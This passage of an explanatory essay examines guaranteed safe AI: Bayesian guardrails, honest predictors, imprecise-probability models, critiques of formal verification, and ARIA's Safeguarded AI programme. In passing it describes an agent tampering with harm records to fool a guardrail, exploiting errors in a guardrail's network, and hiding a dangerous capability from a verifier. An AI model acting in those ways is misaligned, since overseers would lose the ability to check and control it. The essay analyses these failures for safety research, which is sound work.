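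Larger margins make the backup controller intervene more often. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested a one-tenth-scale racing car that switched to a backup controller when its reachable set came too close to danger. Both the size of the reachable sets and the use of the backup controller grew exponentially with the uncertainty in the car's parameters. Predicting over a shorter time keeps the sets smaller but leaves less time to react.

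A monitor cannot detect some changes until they cause a failure. If the probability of a sudden brake failure rises from one in 100,000 trips to one in 10,000, and nothing measurable changes before the brakes fail, the monitor will record only normal driving until the first failure, which will take 10,000 trips on average.

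## What guaranteed safe AI proposals do when several models fit the data

The reachable sets in the last section cover every model consistent with the data, but for a fairly small system, such as a car or a chemical reactor. Guaranteed safe AI would need something similar for much larger parts of the world, where nobody can write down a class of models that is certain to contain the true one. Researchers have proposed two main ways to handle multiple models that fit the data. One assigns a probability to every theory of the world and guards against the worst of the plausible ones. The other keeps a set of models without assigning them probabilities.

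### A posterior over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise. Each theory's posterior probability is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the recorded data, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1. The guardrail needs an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, even though the true theory is unknown.

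Their first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. For a proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, this cautious theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true probability. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only by assigning harm a higher probability.

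The theorem requires the true theory to be on a countable list and to have a prior above zero. It also requires that no two theories on the list predict the same distribution of data, which is identifiability under another name. The two bends from the driving example, one with hidden ice and one with close traffic, break this condition because their logs are statistically identical. The posterior therefore never moves from the prior. Suppose the prior is 20% for ice and 80% for close traffic:

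| | Near misses if the car always brakes early | Near misses if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Ice (20%) | 5.5% | 11% |
| Close traffic (80%) | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Weighted average | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Worse of the two | 9.1% | 11% |

If the bend is actually icy, a car that never brakes early has a near miss on 11% of approaches. But the products for this policy are 0.2 × 11% = 2.2% for ice and 0.8 × 3.8% = 3.0% for close traffic. The guardrail therefore picks close traffic as its cautious theory and reports a risk of 3.8%.

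Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so we cannot know when a guardrail's bound has become valid.

### When the data are not independent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it has seen affects what it does next. For this case Bengio and colleagues use a set of theories instead of a single one. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

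P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) under any theory in the set

The proof works because data generated by the true theory are rarely strong evidence against it. The reciprocal of the theory's posterior never increases on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. The theory stays in the set as long as its posterior stays above that level.

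This version no longer requires the theories to predict different data. At the bend, with δ = 5% and a prior of 20%, α must be below 0.01. Both theories then stay in the set, and the guardrail correctly reports up to 11% for never braking early.

The true theory still needs some prior weight, and nobody knows how much it has. A common type of prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description. A true theory that takes 100 bits to write down then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². If the data can distinguish the theories, the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, because each independent observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the logarithm of the true theory's odds against a rival. For the heated room with noise of 1 degree, an hour with the heater off adds 0.5 to this logarithm for a = 0.8 against a = 0.9, while an hour at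 the constant setting adds nothing. If both theories start with equal weight, removing that rival from the set takes about 9 hours with the heater off when α is 0.01 and about 145 when it is 4 × 10⁻³².

If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior for independent data concentrates on the theories that come closest to it in predicting those data. These theories may still be wrong about the harm from an action that rarely appears in the data.

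### The price of caution

Suppose the car is allowed near misses on at most 6% of approaches to the bend. Always braking early meets this limit if there is ice, and never braking early meets it if there is close traffic. Neither policy meets it under both theories, so the guardrail rejects both and the car has to take another road. A guardrail that used the weighted average would estimate a near-miss rate of 5.2% for never braking early and allow it, but if the bend is icy, the true rate is twice that.

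Bengio and colleagues used a simulated game to measure how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. The agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features earn a reward, so there are 1,024 possible rules, and the agent gives them equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The actions with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe.

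With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The test was also a favourable case, since the true rule was always on a short list of candidates.

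A limit on each action's risk also permits a lot of harm in total. Even a guardrail that used the true rule had a high rate of explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because the risk compounds over the game's 25 steps.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce overcaution. They also leave open how to compute the posterior for realistic theories. A neural network could estimate it, but the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

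Some theories can be separated only by data from the kind of failure the guardrail is meant to prevent. In one theory, the variable H means that harm has occurred, and in another it means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same observations, so their relative odds don't change from the prior. If an agent tampers with the record, the observations favour the second theory, because they come from the record. With a small enough α, both theories remain in the set until the first failure. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest counting tampering itself as harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

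### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A posterior over theories of the whole world is far too large to compute, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and that network could be unsafe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from records that somebody made a claim, and the training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

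Their main theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous even behind this guardrail. It states that at any point in training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards such errors. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to be finite, so its force depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

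The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by the real world. At the icy bend, a perfectly honest predictor would report the weighted average of 5.2% for never braking early. The theorem counts this answer as having no error, although the true figure is 11%. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Their argument for accuracy separately assumes that some model in the class is correct, that the mechanisms behind future events have already operated in the past, and that, as data grow, they eventually reveal everything about the model that observable facts could. Even then, two causal models can agree on all observable facts. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds in one model, and the reverse holds in the other.

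If the result holds, it gives grounds for thinking that a predictor's errors won't be coordinated in a way that causes harm. It doesn't address the separate danger of a lack of data. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself can get closer to the truth only with more informative data.

### Sets of models without probabilities

The other route uses no prior. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. The theory strand of the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) aims for a single mathematical framework that covers both Knightian uncertainty and uncertainty that can be given probabilities. Ammann lists a progression from deterministic models to probabilistic models and then to imprecise probability, in which a model gives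 a range of probabilities instead of one number. At the bend, the risk of never braking early would range from 3.8% to 11% under such a model, and a verifier would use the 11%.

This approach can leave the hardest parts of the world undescribed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. For example, the only assumption could be that a pedestrian moves at no more than 2 metres per second. Three seconds later, the pedestrian is within 6 metres of where they started, and a car that stays out of that circle is safe whatever the pedestrian intends. After 30 seconds, the circle has a radius of 60 metres and blocks the whole street. Planning further ahead requires a narrower set, and choosing one takes knowledge of how pedestrians behave. Even the maximum speed is an assumption, which a pedestrian could exceed by running.

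A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues doubts that such conservatism helps much, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. For example, if the specification forbids an AI system to release code that exploits unknown security holes, the model has to distinguish such code from harmless code. If the model is too vague to tell them apart, both would have to be rejected.

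### The dispute over whether models can match the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object mainly to the models behind the proofs. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to simplified representations of the world, not to the world. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land. Dickson adds that a useful physical model would need detailed data about starting conditions, and that such data are rarely available.

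Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

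Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both that proposal and the 2024 framework, replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect current theories to be completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to present AI systems. But general laws are not enough to determine the facts of a particular case. The heated room obeys well-understood physics, yet we can't tell from its temperature log how much heat escapes through the window.

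Omohundro's other, stronger reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not have to verify arbitrary ones. Engineers can also design systems to be identifiable, for instance by fitting a sensor to the window or building a lock whose code an inspector can read. This works for firewalls and factory equipment, but not for pathogens or crowds, which engineers cannot redesign.

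*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework, argues that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a proof can rely on a model that correctly keeps a temperature within an upper bound of 50 degrees, even if the model doesn't predict the temperature itself. Such a model also needs only a range of starting states instead of complete starting conditions. This answers much of Dickson's objection but not Hatfield-Dodds's, since somebody still has to show that the real temperature will stay below 50.

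The reply's example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that its developers had fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and simulating it with three springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. By the reply's own account, this abstraction has no certified error bound. Winning matches is evidence that the model is useful for playing, but verification would require a bound on the model's error.

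The reply also proposes requiring less of the model. In one design, an advanced controller runs only as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then checks only a few steps ahead at a time, so the model's errors have little time to grow. However, the claim that the backup can recover from a given state is also a claim about the world, and it concerns states near the edge of safety, where data are usually scarce.

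The critics and defenders disagree less about the strength of the guarantees. Dickson objects to promises of zero failures. Dalrymple conceded in an earlier post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, and aimed to bound the probability instead. The reply also accepts weaker guarantees that become reliable only as computing power grows. These guarantees, like the disinterested predictor, would still depend on whatever the data did not determine.

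### Does a dangerous AI show that good models exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. Such a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

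The argument partly answers the claim that chaos or complexity makes all such prediction hopeless, because the same obstacles would defeat the AI system's plans. But acting reliably requires less prediction than it seems to. One of the controllers trained from video, for example, solved its task with a model that soon became inaccurate. A planner can also choose plans that avoid whatever it can't predict. It needs only one plan that works, and 90% reliability may be enough, while a verifier has to cover everything that could follow from a policy and may need to rule out failures that happen once in 100,000 steps. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, which an AI system can cause without predicting anything.

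Even if the AI system has an accurate model, the verifier may not be able to identify it. Suppose an AI system learned the code to the silent combination lock on the radiation source by watching an employee. The system has an accurate model, since it can open the door every time, but the verifier has a log of a million failed attempts, which is equally consistent with a lock that never opens. To infer the code from the system's behaviour, the verifier would need evidence that the system can open the door, and a system with a dangerous plan has reason to hide that ability.

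If the AI system and the verifier have the same data, the AI system may still do better because its learning method happens to favour the right model among those that fit. The verifier could adopt the same method, but would then need a reason to believe that it favours the right model in this case. A long record of correct predictions is one such reason, but for rare failures it would have to be extremely long.

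Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either. This seems right for a fixed system in a fixed environment, but people can change the environment. For example, an engineer can make the door safe to open by removing the radiation source from the room, without learning anything about the lock.

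### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. It originally divided the programme into tools for writing and checking models, machine learning, and real-world applications. The machine-learning part was the most directly concerned with obtaining good world models. It was meant to use frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world dynamics, and to train autonomous systems that a verifier could check.

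In late 2025 the agency stopped selecting a team for the next phase of that work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that a dedicated research team had become less valuable because frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. Ammann reports in the May 2026 thesis that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to a broader set of tools instead. The thesis also abandons early international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, and focuses instead on making society more resilient.

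Ammann's programme also changed its applications. It dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical processes such as power grids, though the first-phase projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The stated reasons are that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that cybersecurity is where the need is most urgent. Dalrymple, who has since moved from director to technical adviser, told ARIA that software also gives faster feedback, and so earlier results. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of critical infrastructure.

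None of these reasons concerns identifiability, but software has an advantage there too, because engineers can observe a program and also read its source code, which specifies what it does even in its rarest states. This advantage ends where the outcome depends on hardware, users or the weather. Ammann plans to move towards those areas in stages, first to code verified against models of the hardware and later to control systems in energy, transport and medicine.

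Proofs have become much easier to get. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so modelling is a larger share of the remaining difficulty. Ammann notes that as proof search scales up, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof checker catches errors in a proof, but it will accept a valid proof about the wrong model. AI systems can also help to write better models, and ARIA's decision depends on that. At the two bends, however, even an ideal modeller with the same log could at best list both theories.

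The thesis also lists scientific modelling as a later application, including epidemiology, climate and the economy. Because causes are uncertain in these fields, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. If that means consistency with the evidence, it can be a weak standard. In the simulated epidemic, models that disagreed widely about total infections all fit the same case counts.
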